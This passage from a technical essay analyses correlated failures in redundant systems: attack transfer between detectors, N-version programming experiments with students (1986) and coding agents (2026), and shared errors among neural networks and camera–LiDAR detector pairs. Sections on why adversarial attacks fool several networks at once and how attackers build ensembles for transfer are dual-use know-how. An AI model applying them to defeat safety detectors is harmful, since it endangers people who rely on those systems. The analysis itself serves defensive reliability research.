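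Attacks can create dependence between detectors even when all clean objects are equally hard to detect and all attacked objects are equally hard to detect. Suppose detectors A and B have the miss rates from the earlier tables, 10% and 5% on clean objects and 90% and 50% on attacked ones, and their misses are independent within each group. If an attacker alters 1% of all objects, A misses 10.8% overall and B misses 5.45%. If their misses were also independent overall, both would miss 0.59% of objects. Instead, both miss 0.945%, or 1.6 times as many. Attacked objects make up 1% of the total but almost half of the joint misses.

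The excess has a simple form. If w is the share of objects under attack, the covariance is

w × (1 − w) × (rise in A's miss rate) × (rise in B's miss rate)

which here is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.0036. It is zero if the attack affects only one detector, as when an attacker alters a camera's image file and leaves the point cloud untouched. It is positive whenever the attack raises both miss rates, even if the attacker uses two separate methods, one per sensor, that exploit unrelated weaknesses. The link between the failures is then the attacker's decision to strike both sensors at once.

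The share of attacked objects also changes the result, although the detectors stay the same:

| Share of objects attacked | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.59% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.95% | 1.71% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |

An experimenter who pools clean and attacked objects can get almost any ratio between 1 and about 3 by changing the mixture. Reporting the two groups in separate tables avoids this.

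### Why one attack can fool several networks

The mixture example assumes that an attack raises both miss rates. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why attacks transfer, mostly for image classifiers that take the same kind of input.

One explanation is that networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar fragile patterns, so a change that disrupts those patterns can fool them all. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a conjecture by Ilyas and colleagues that standard image datasets contain two kinds of useful patterns. Some are recognisable to people and survive small changes to the image. Others predict the label well but mean nothing to a person, and slight noise can alter them. Training favours any pattern that helps predict labels, so networks learn the fragile ones too.

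Yang and colleagues tested whether networks share weaknesses by altering an image slightly until one network's internal response matched its response to an unrelated image. If a second network also gave the altered image the unrelated image's label, the two shared the weakness. They then trained small groups of classifiers so that each learned to resist the altered images made for the others. Attacks almost stopped transferring within a group, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. Because reducing the shared weaknesses also reduced transfer, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that those weaknesses cause it. It also suggests that networks share fragile patterns because of ordinary training, and that accurate networks can avoid sharing them. But the classifiers all had the same architecture and took small photographs as input. A camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector can't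 share a fragile pattern of pixels, but they could both depend on something in the scene that affects both inputs, such as an object's outline.

A second explanation concerns gradients. A network's gradient at an input is the direction of change that increases its error fastest, and many attacks follow it. If two networks' gradients point in similar directions, a change that increases one network's error will probably increase the other's. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove an exact version for linear models, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its values. Take an attack of size η built on one model. For a second model with weights w, the attack reduces the margin, the amount by which the model is on the correct side of its decision boundary, by

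η × (length of w) × cos(angle between the two models' weights)

When the two models' weights are 60 degrees apart, the second model loses half as much margin as it would if the weights pointed the same way, and at 90 degrees it loses none.

Neural networks aren't linear, so their gradients change as the input changes, and gradients that agree at the starting image may no longer agree by the end of the attack. Theories that link transfer to gradient similarity therefore also consider how smooth the networks are, according to the survey of earlier work in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues report that a group of networks trained by an earlier method to have dissimilar gradients was still highly vulnerable. The gradients of a camera–LiDAR pair can't be compared directly, because one describes changes to pixels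 and the other describes changes to point coordinates. Both must first be expressed in terms of something the sensors share, such as the shape of the object.

A third explanation is that two networks share some of the directions in which a small change can fool them, which need not be the steepest directions for either network. An attacker who finds a shared direction can fool both. Yang and colleagues plotted the decisions of three normally trained classifiers around one test image and found that all three were vulnerable along the same direction. Their plot covers only a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, so it doesn't show how large the overlap is. Two randomly placed 100-dimensional sets of directions in a 10,000-dimensional space would generally have none in common, so an overlap needs a cause, and similar training data is an obvious candidate.

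These accounts are compatible, since networks that learn the same fragile patterns would likely have similar gradients and overlapping vulnerable directions. None of them is a reason to expect an arbitrary attack on a camera-only detector to also fool a LiDAR-only one.

### Diversity on the attacker's side

An attacker can improve the chance of transfer by building an attack on several networks at once. Yao and colleagues analysed this strategy by asking how much error an altered input causes on average across a whole distribution of possible networks. They define its transferability error as the gap between that average and the highest average that any equally small change could cause. For squared error, they show that

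transferability error = a constant − vulnerability − diversity

Vulnerability is the error of the networks' averaged prediction, and diversity is the variance of their predictions on the altered input. The attack transfers better when the networks are wrong on average and disagree. Yao and colleagues note that an attacker can't generally maximise both vulnerability and diversity. They also derive an upper bound on the transferability error, which supports using more networks, more varied ones and, where the networks overfit, simpler ones.

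The variance in the Eckhardt–Lee equation measures how difficulty varies between inputs, whereas Yao and colleagues measure how predictions vary between networks on one input. Networks can have a high average error without failing together. Suppose the correct output is +1 and a negative output counts as a mistake. If two networks both output −1, both are wrong and their average squared error is 4. If they output −3 and +1, only the first is wrong, but the average squared error is 8. By this measure, an attack that causes the second pair of outputs transfers better, although a car that brakes on either network's report would stop only in that case.

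The analysis also assumes that the attacked network comes from the same distribution as the networks used to build the attack. That is reasonable for two image classifiers with similar training, but a LiDAR-only detector doesn't come from a distribution of camera networks.

### Diversity on the defender's side

Hsu and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which a defender has many models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and an attacker targets one of them. Their basic bound is that, on attacked inputs, two models' error rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which the models give different answers. If an attack makes model A wrong on 90% of inputs, and model B gives a different answer from A on 20% of them, both models must be wrong on at least 70% of all the inputs.

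The bound shows that disagreement is necessary for protection, but it may not be enough, since two models can give different wrong answers. The models must also disagree on the attacked inputs, which the defender may not have seen. In their experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues measured disagreement on clean data instead. On four of six datasets, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree were clearly more likely to resist the attack, with rank correlations above 0.7. The relationship was weaker on the other two, where some trees that agreed completely with the attacked tree on clean data still did well under attack.

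Two further theorems concern a group of k models that decide by majority vote, where the attack fools each model with probability at most p, and p is below one half. The first assumes that the models' failures are independent, and its bound on the group's failure rate shrinks exponentially as k grows. The second allows correlations between pairs of models, but assumes that none exceeds a limit ρ. With p = 0.2, the two bounds are:

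| Number of models | Failures independent | Correlation up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.6% | 24% |
| 101 | below one in a billion | 16% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% |

If the models' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate cannot fall below 15%, however many models the defender adds. With 11 models, the bound is weaker than the 20% limit for a single model. The real failure rate may be much lower than these bounds, but much of the first guarantee comes from assuming that the models fail independently.

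Neither theorem proves that its assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the failures of sufficiently diverse models "might be treated as largely independent events". By the Eckhardt–Lee result, models drawn at random from one population fail independently only if all attacked inputs are equally difficult, which is unlikely when some objects are close and clear while others are distant or partly hidden. A limit on correlation is a weaker assumption, but a defender still has to measure the correlation on attacked inputs, and it may change with the attack. If an attack fools each model more than half the time, neither theorem applies.

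## Experiments with independently written programs

The Eckhardt–Lee theory predicts that separately written programs will share failures, but not how many. Researchers have counted these failures in N-version programming, first with student programmers in the 1980s and again in 2026 with AI systems that write code.

### The conjecture behind N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Hardware engineers already protected critical equipment by running three copies of a component and taking a majority vote, but copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming instead uses versions that separate teams write from the same specification without consulting each other. With three versions, the system gives the right output whenever at least two of them do.

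Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming was that if programmers work independently, their remaining mistakes are unlikely to cause similar errors at the same point in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, object that no experiment could test phrases such as "low probability" because they have no number attached. An experiment can test statistical independence, which some engineers assumed when they calculated reliability. If three versions each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, a majority vote fails on about 3 inputs in a million.

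Advocates also expected to save money. If voting made the system reliable, each version could be less reliable than a program that had to work alone, and developers could test two versions by comparing their outputs on many inputs, without working out the right answers. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals. Both systems compared the programs' outputs and fell back to a safe state if they differed. This can't detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

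Knight and Leveson cite two earlier warning signs, a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then running in Europe and an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that found 21 related faults. But nobody had designed an experiment to test whether the failures were independent.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson recruited nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, originally from an aerospace company. Each program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points lie on a straight line or whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers into a decision on whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produces 241 yes/no results,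 most of them intermediate, and Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if any result was wrong.

They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. Every finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, because using the same set for all of them would have filtered out the shared faults the experiment was meant to find. This filter was fairly weak, since a program that fails on 700 inputs in a million has an 87% chance of passing it.

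Knight and Leveson then checked the programs' results on a million random inputs against those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million cases. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would cover about twenty years of use.

Individually the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus give the number of programs with at least one failure as 24, but the table in the 1986 paper lists 21.) Yet many of the failures fell on the same inputs:

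| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. The excess is far larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence at these failure rates.

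Knight and Leveson had expected that students at the same university might make similar mistakes, but every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both Virginia and Irvine. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to share fewer than one failure.

### Which faults coincided

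Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They offered two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which fits a questionnaire in which the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, programmers may also make many unique mistakes, but compilers and testing catch more of those than of the common ones.

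Programs with the same fault can fail on mostly different inputs or on many of the same ones. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. In another case, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

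Programs with different faults can also fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated logical errors that caused correlated failures, and concluded that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. They also thought that minor changes in how the programs were developed would do little to reduce such faults. Comparing source code for common mistakes can therefore overstate or understate how often the programs fail together.

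### The dispute over method

Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, blamed the result on how Knight and Leveson produced the programs. Avizienis criticized the "casual programming process" and the use of classroom programmers. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. The advocates also cited their own six-program study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which paid students worked in pairs and each pair used a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more, again with one identical pair, and code inspection found six, all unrelated.

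Knight and Leveson replied that these were counts of faults, while a voter compares outputs, and that the UCLA study reported no test of whether the failures were independent. On program quality, their 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs. They also argued that the UCLA specification restricted programmers more than theirs did. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, while theirs was about six pages long and described only what the program should do.

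Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors, because otherwise the voter finds no majority and produces nothing. Knight and Leveson answered that voting is meant to keep the system working, and that by Joseph's standard any program could be made perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Which definition of failure matters depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on, as the Swedish signals did.

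The best evidence against the critics came from another group, in a NASA-led experiment published in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers from four universities wrote 20 programs using a development method close to the one at UCLA, and the team, which included Kelly, ran them on about 921,000 inputs. The team also rejected independence.

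This doesn't prove that a stricter process would have no effect. Knight and Leveson said their critics would need to compare two processes on the same task, and no experiment had done that. Their own conclusion covered only one application and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience.

### Whether voting helps anyway

Voting can be worthwhile even when failures are dependent. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version*, published as *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton (1997) reanalysed the 1986 data to ask whether a developer with a fixed budget should write several ordinary programs or one excellent one. Hatton concluded that parallel versions are significantly better than the state of the art, especially where failure is expensive.

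The 1986 data show a large gain from majority voting. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates that a single program failed on average on about 698 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 37, averaged over all possible triples. This is a 19-fold improvement, compared with about 640-fold if failures had been independent. Eight of the 27 programs were at least 19 times more reliable than the average one, enough to match the average triple, though nobody could have identified them with 200 tests.

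Hatton also argued that the gain from voting grows as the individual programs get better. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set, so that the rest resembled the output of a better development process. The gain fell from 19-fold to 11-fold after they removed the single worst program, but rose to 92-fold after they removed fifteen. They read this as broadly supporting Hatton.

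The NASA data pointed the other way. That team had run its programs in six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors, so the same programs were more reliable in some conditions than in others:

| Failures of a single program, per million inputs | Improvement from majority voting |
|---|---|
| 38 | 2-fold |
| 73 | 4-fold |
| 83 | 5-fold |
| 472 | 3-fold |
| 6,387 | 64-fold |
| 28,928 | 12-fold |

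Voting helped least in the four conditions in which single programs rarely failed. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their preliminary modelling showed that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and they doubted that anyone could predict which. So Hatton's argument holds for the programs of 1986, but developers can't assume that it holds for better ones.

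### The same specification given to coding agents

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that after 1986 the method interested mainly people working on safety-critical systems. Language models have made additional versions cheap. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. An agent consists of a language model and software that lets it use tools. They combined five such software packages with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

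They kept the original fifteen examples, the 200-case acceptance test and the million random inputs, and still counted any wrong result among the 241 as a failure. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Twelve of the others produced no usable program file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

The programs that passed were generally better than the students' programs. Of the 48, 27 never failed, and only one failed more than 1,000 times. But 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, when 115.36 would be expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20). The overlap was worse among programs written in the same language. For example, 419 inputs caused at least two of the 13 Pascal programs to fail, when fewer than three would be expected under independence.

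Using different agents did little to reduce the correlation between programs' failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents for which phi was defined, 87 had a phi of 1 and 50 had a phi of zero or below. Of the 52 pairs from the same agent, 34 had a phi of 1. Few pairs had a phi between 0 and 1, because the failing programs mostly fell into two groups, those with one particular mistake and those without it.

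The mistake was in conditions 9 and 14 of the fifteen, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents computed the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees. In that case, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumscribed circle is bigger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumscribed circle a radius of 13. If the condition sets a radius of 6, the points fit, but the faulty program returns that they don't. The mistake rarely affected the output, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

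Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits conditions 3 and 10, where the wording allows two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers at limited precision. It fits the circle error less well, since the smallest circle around three points is well defined and the agents used a shortcut that gives the wrong circle. The circle error more closely resembles the common faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which they blamed on gaps in their students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

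### What voting did for the agents' programs

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible triples from the 48 programs and let each triple vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average combines different results for different triples. The published totals exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 triples (31%) would contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program would have a 38% chance of being one of the 18, so on these inputs voting would reduce the risk of failure only from 38% to 31%.

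Most of the fall in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the mean would fall only from about 173 for single programs to about 123 for triples.

The two experiments compare as follows:

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
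| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures, three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' and had a lower coincidence ratio, 3.7 against 10, but their groups of three voting programs failed more than three times as often. This can happen because the ratio counts an input once whether two or eighteen programs fail on it, while the result of a three-program vote depends heavily on how many fail. The comparison is approximate because the two teams generated their random inputs differently and used different reference programs.

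The 2026 result also depends on a single specification. Ron and colleagues had each combination write only one program, so they can't say how much the counts would change if the agents tried again. They suggest that overlapping training data and related models may explain the shared mistakes, but the experiment can't separate these causes from the difficulty of the geometry, which also troubled the students.

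### Mixing models, languages and prompts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of tasks. They didn't use the missile specification, although Ghanem describes both 2026 studies as repetitions of the 1986 experiment. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They then discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests.

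To measure how much voting achieves, they took the average reliability of the programs in a group and the reliability a majority vote would reach if their failures were independent. They then calculated what share of the possible gain the real vote delivered. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, an independent vote would solve 95% and the real vote solves 91%, the share is 3/7, or 0.43. The measured shares were:

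| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made much more difference than using different languages, and varying the prompt style made almost none. Even so, voting achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and that share hardly changed when the number of programs rose from three to five. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

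The independence baseline assumes that all tests for a problem are equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledged this and analysed ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. The mean z for a pair of programs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which they interpret as stronger correlation on hard inputs. Part of the difference may arise because z grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests.

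Some combinations did much better than average. The two models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Adding a weaker model can hurt a vote more through its mistakes than it helps by making different ones. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost, so their figures don't show whether the best current systems would complement each other better.

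They also read through about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same underlying fault of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. The students who compared cosines in 1986 had also shared a mistake that rarely made their programs fail on the same input. Programs can therefore share a weakness even when the measured correlation between their failures is low, and a different set of test inputs might make them fail together.

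## Errors that separately trained models share on ordinary inputs

The students of 1986 and the coding agents of 2026 made some of the same mistakes because they worked from the same specification and had similar gaps in their knowledge. A neural network instead learns its rules, which depend on its training data, architecture and random starting values. Researchers can vary one of these at a time and test, on ordinary inputs, which differences between two networks reduce their shared errors.

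### Data, architecture and starting values

Gottschalk and colleagues ran this test in 2021 on pairs of small image classifiers. They used handwritten letters in 26 classes and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The standard network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and the alternative had three. Starting values came from either of two common random distributions, and the training images were divided into two non-overlapping sets. The researchers tried all eight combinations of these three factors, with ten runs of each, and calculated phi for each pair.

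| | Letters: phi | Letters: average accuracy | Photographs: phi | Photographs: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate training data | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Within each row, changing the architecture or the starting values moved phi by no more than 0.01. Statistical tests rejected independence for every combination.

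Training on separate data lowered phi but not the share of images that both networks got wrong, which the redundancy formula gives from phi and the average accuracy. For letters, this share was about 6.5% with either shared or separate data. For photographs, it was about 22% with shared data and 26% with separate data. The networks trained on separate photographs were less accurate individually, which outweighed the fall in correlation. Gottschalk et al. trained every network on only half of the images to keep the comparison fair, but the accuracies still differed.

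Adding one layer changes an architecture only slightly. Li and colleagues compared more dissimilar methods on CIFAR-10, including decision-tree methods, simple neural networks and convolutional networks. Errors coincided strongly between two tree methods, between two simple networks and between two convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly related to those of the other methods. Large differences in architecture may therefore matter where small ones do not. The evidence is thin, though, because Li and colleagues trained each model on only 2,000 photographs, tested it on 500 and did not try to optimise its accuracy. They also reported correlations as phi_K, not phi.

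### Confident mistakes

If two networks shared errors only because some inputs are harder than others, they would fail independently on inputs of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by sorting the test images by the two networks' entropy, a measure of how unsure they were, and dividing the images into eight equal groups. Entropy is low when a network gives nearly all its probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability over many.

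Phi stayed above zero within the groups. Among the images on which the networks were least confident, it was between 0.25 and 0.45 for letters and between 0.23 and 0.36 for photographs. Among those on which they were most confident, it was close to 1.

The high values are partly a result of the method. Two networks that are both nearly certain will usually give the same answer, so they will be right or wrong together. Each group also contains images of varying difficulty, because entropy measures difficulty only roughly. The pattern still matters to anyone who plans to discard uncertain outputs and trust the rest, because the errors that remain are the ones the networks share most.

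### Training networks to make different mistakes

Since ordinary training left the errors correlated, Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It applies when one network gives a wrong answer, and it grows with the probability that the other network gives to the same wrong answer. In symbols, each such case adds

λ × (−log(1 − q))

where q is that probability and λ sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary accuracy. Suppose one network reads a handwritten "l" as an "i". If the other gives "i" a probability of 0.9, the penalty before weighting is 2.3, and if it gives "i" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. The second network can reduce the penalty by choosing the right answer or by choosing a different wrong one.

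With λ at 0, two networks trained on letters averaged just over 91% accuracy. At 200, phi fell below 0.3, but accuracy fell to about 72% and the tests still rejected independence. The best setting was λ near 7.5, where phi was around 0.5. Adding the two networks' probabilities then gave a combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate than the 93.5% of an ordinary pair. In the group of letters on which the networks were least sure, phi dropped from 0.44 to 0.07. For photographs, the same setting reduced phi only from 0.33 to 0.21.

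Larger groups gained little more. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks together on letters and compared them with five trained in the usual way:

| | Ordinary training | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi between pairs | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 |
| At least one of five right | 96% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| At least three of five right | 92% | 90% | 64% | 96% |
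| Accuracy of the weakest network | 91% | 85% | 39% | – |

Five ordinary networks all misread the same 4% or so of letters. If their errors had been independent, they would all have misread about 6 letters in a million. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation between their errors mainly by making four of the five networks much worse, while one stayed at 91% accuracy. Another version of the penalty, which targeted the correlation directly, made it negative but improved the group's results less than the first version.

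Gottschalk and colleagues found that a penalty can reduce the overlap between two networks' errors, but beyond a certain point it does so by creating new errors. Detector developers might run into the same limit.

### Different views of the same object

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors using 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional point clouds. For each of five networks, they rotated the same digit by a different fixed angle and flattened it into a two-dimensional picture. One network might receive a digit almost face on and another a view from a steep angle, in which some strokes overlap.

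Mean phi fell to 0.24 with ordinary training, far below any value reached with separate training data. The penalty did not help here. At λ = 100 it lowered phi to 0.15, but the chance that at least one network was right fell from 97% to 88%.

Even with a phi of 0.24, the networks shared many errors. Each of the five was between 70% and 82% accurate, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of digits. In fact, they were all wrong on about 3%. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even the lowest correlation in their experiments would cut the test data needed for automated driving by at most a factor of ten.

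The views also all came from the same point cloud, so a badly written digit looked badly written in all of them. A camera and a laser scanner differ more than these views did, and Gottschalk and colleagues left open whether their penalty would help a real pair of sensors on a harder task such as object detection.

### Larger and newer models

More recent studies cover a much wider range of models and also find shared errors. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to label crops and other land cover in an aerial image of farmland. The image is hyperspectral, meaning that each pixel records brightness in many narrow wavelength bands, here 204. The models ranged from a simple linear method to transformers and other recent designs. Faghih and colleagues gave each model the same tuning budget and kept test pixels away from training pixels,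 so that a model couldn't score well by recognising neighbours of pixels it had trained on.

All ten architectures misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels (about 3%) in each of five repetitions. If ten models each failed independently on 20% of pixels, all ten would fail together on about 1 pixel in 10 million. In one repetition, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that every model misclassified came from labelling one particular class as another. Those two classes are never adjacent in the scene, so blurred field boundaries can't explain the confusion. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look alike in the recorded wavelengths. If so, no architecture trained on these data would reliably separate them, but a sensor that measures something else might.

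The models in that study were trained on the same images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They came from eight families, and some were differently sized versions of one design. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical summary of these correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

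Higher accuracy may not make models' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that work mainly with text, found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be concentrated on inputs that other accurate models also get wrong.

People and image models can reach similar accuracy while making quite different mistakes. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 58 models with 19 volunteers on heavily distorted pictures. The best models matched or beat the best volunteers on accuracy, but error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. The study measured agreement only between people and models, and a car with two detectors needs the same measurement between its detectors.

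### A camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector

Cao and colleagues provide that measurement for a real pair, StreamPETR and TransFusion-L, which share more misses on nuScenes than independence predicts. Repeating the calculation for each band of distance from the car gives these figures:

| Distance | Camera-only detector misses | LiDAR-only detector misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Phi |
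|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Cao and colleagues published the shares of objects that both, one or neither detector found. The last two columns are arithmetic on those shares.

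Phi rises steadily with distance, while the coincidence ratio falls from 1.8 under 10 metres to 1.2 beyond 50, where high miss rates limit how high it can go. Each detector finds a smaller share of the other's misses at long range. Under 10 metres, the camera-only detector found 67% of the objects that the LiDAR-only detector missed, compared with 6% beyond 50 metres. The LiDAR-only detector found 72% of the camera-only detector's misses under 10 metres and 24% beyond 50.

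The second detector is therefore most useful close to the car, where a miss is most dangerous. *VaLID* (2024) reports a similar result on KITTI, an older driving dataset, where camera-based detectors found some objects that a LiDAR-based one missed.

Distance raises both difficulty functions. Hidden or plain-looking objects add to the camera's trouble because their depth is ambiguous too, as *SARFusion* (2026) explains.

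### How much distance explains

Distance accounts for only part of the shared misses. The figures for the four distance bands average to those for all objects only if the bands hold roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects, from near to far. If the detectors failed independently within each band, they would jointly miss 23.6% of all objects, compared with 21.3% predicted without the bands and 31.2% observed. By this calculation, differences between the four bands explain about a quarter of the excess over the 21.3% prediction.

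Distant objects don't account for the rest of the correlation either. Cao and colleagues put the detectors' joint range limit near 50 metres, so both detectors may have been unable to detect some objects beyond it. Excluding all objects beyond that limit lowers phi only from 0.40 to about 0.34.

Other properties of the objects also matter within each band, such as the number of laser points that fall on them. In the decision rules that Cao and colleagues derived, neither detector is trustworthy for objects beyond 50 metres with fewer than five points, which held in 91% of cases. For cars within 30 metres with at least 50 points, both detectors usually succeeded, and that rule held in 89% of cases. The point count is probably also related to how much of the camera image an object fills, since an object that is small, far away or mostly hidden returns few points and fills few pixels.

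Cao and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of the four outcomes would occur for an object from its distance, direction, size, class, visibility and number of points. On driving scenes it had not been trained on, the model scored 0.81 out of a perfect 1 for objects that both detectors missed and 0.45 for objects that only the camera-only detector found. Shared misses are thus fairly predictable from the object itself, as one would expect from a difficulty function. Objects that only the camera-only detector finds are harder to predict.

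The type of object changes the correlation too:

| Class | Camera-only detector misses | LiDAR-only detector misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 0.51 |
| Car | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| Traffic cone | 53.0% | 55.5% | 38.7% | 29.4% | 0.37 |
| Pedestrian | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycle | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |

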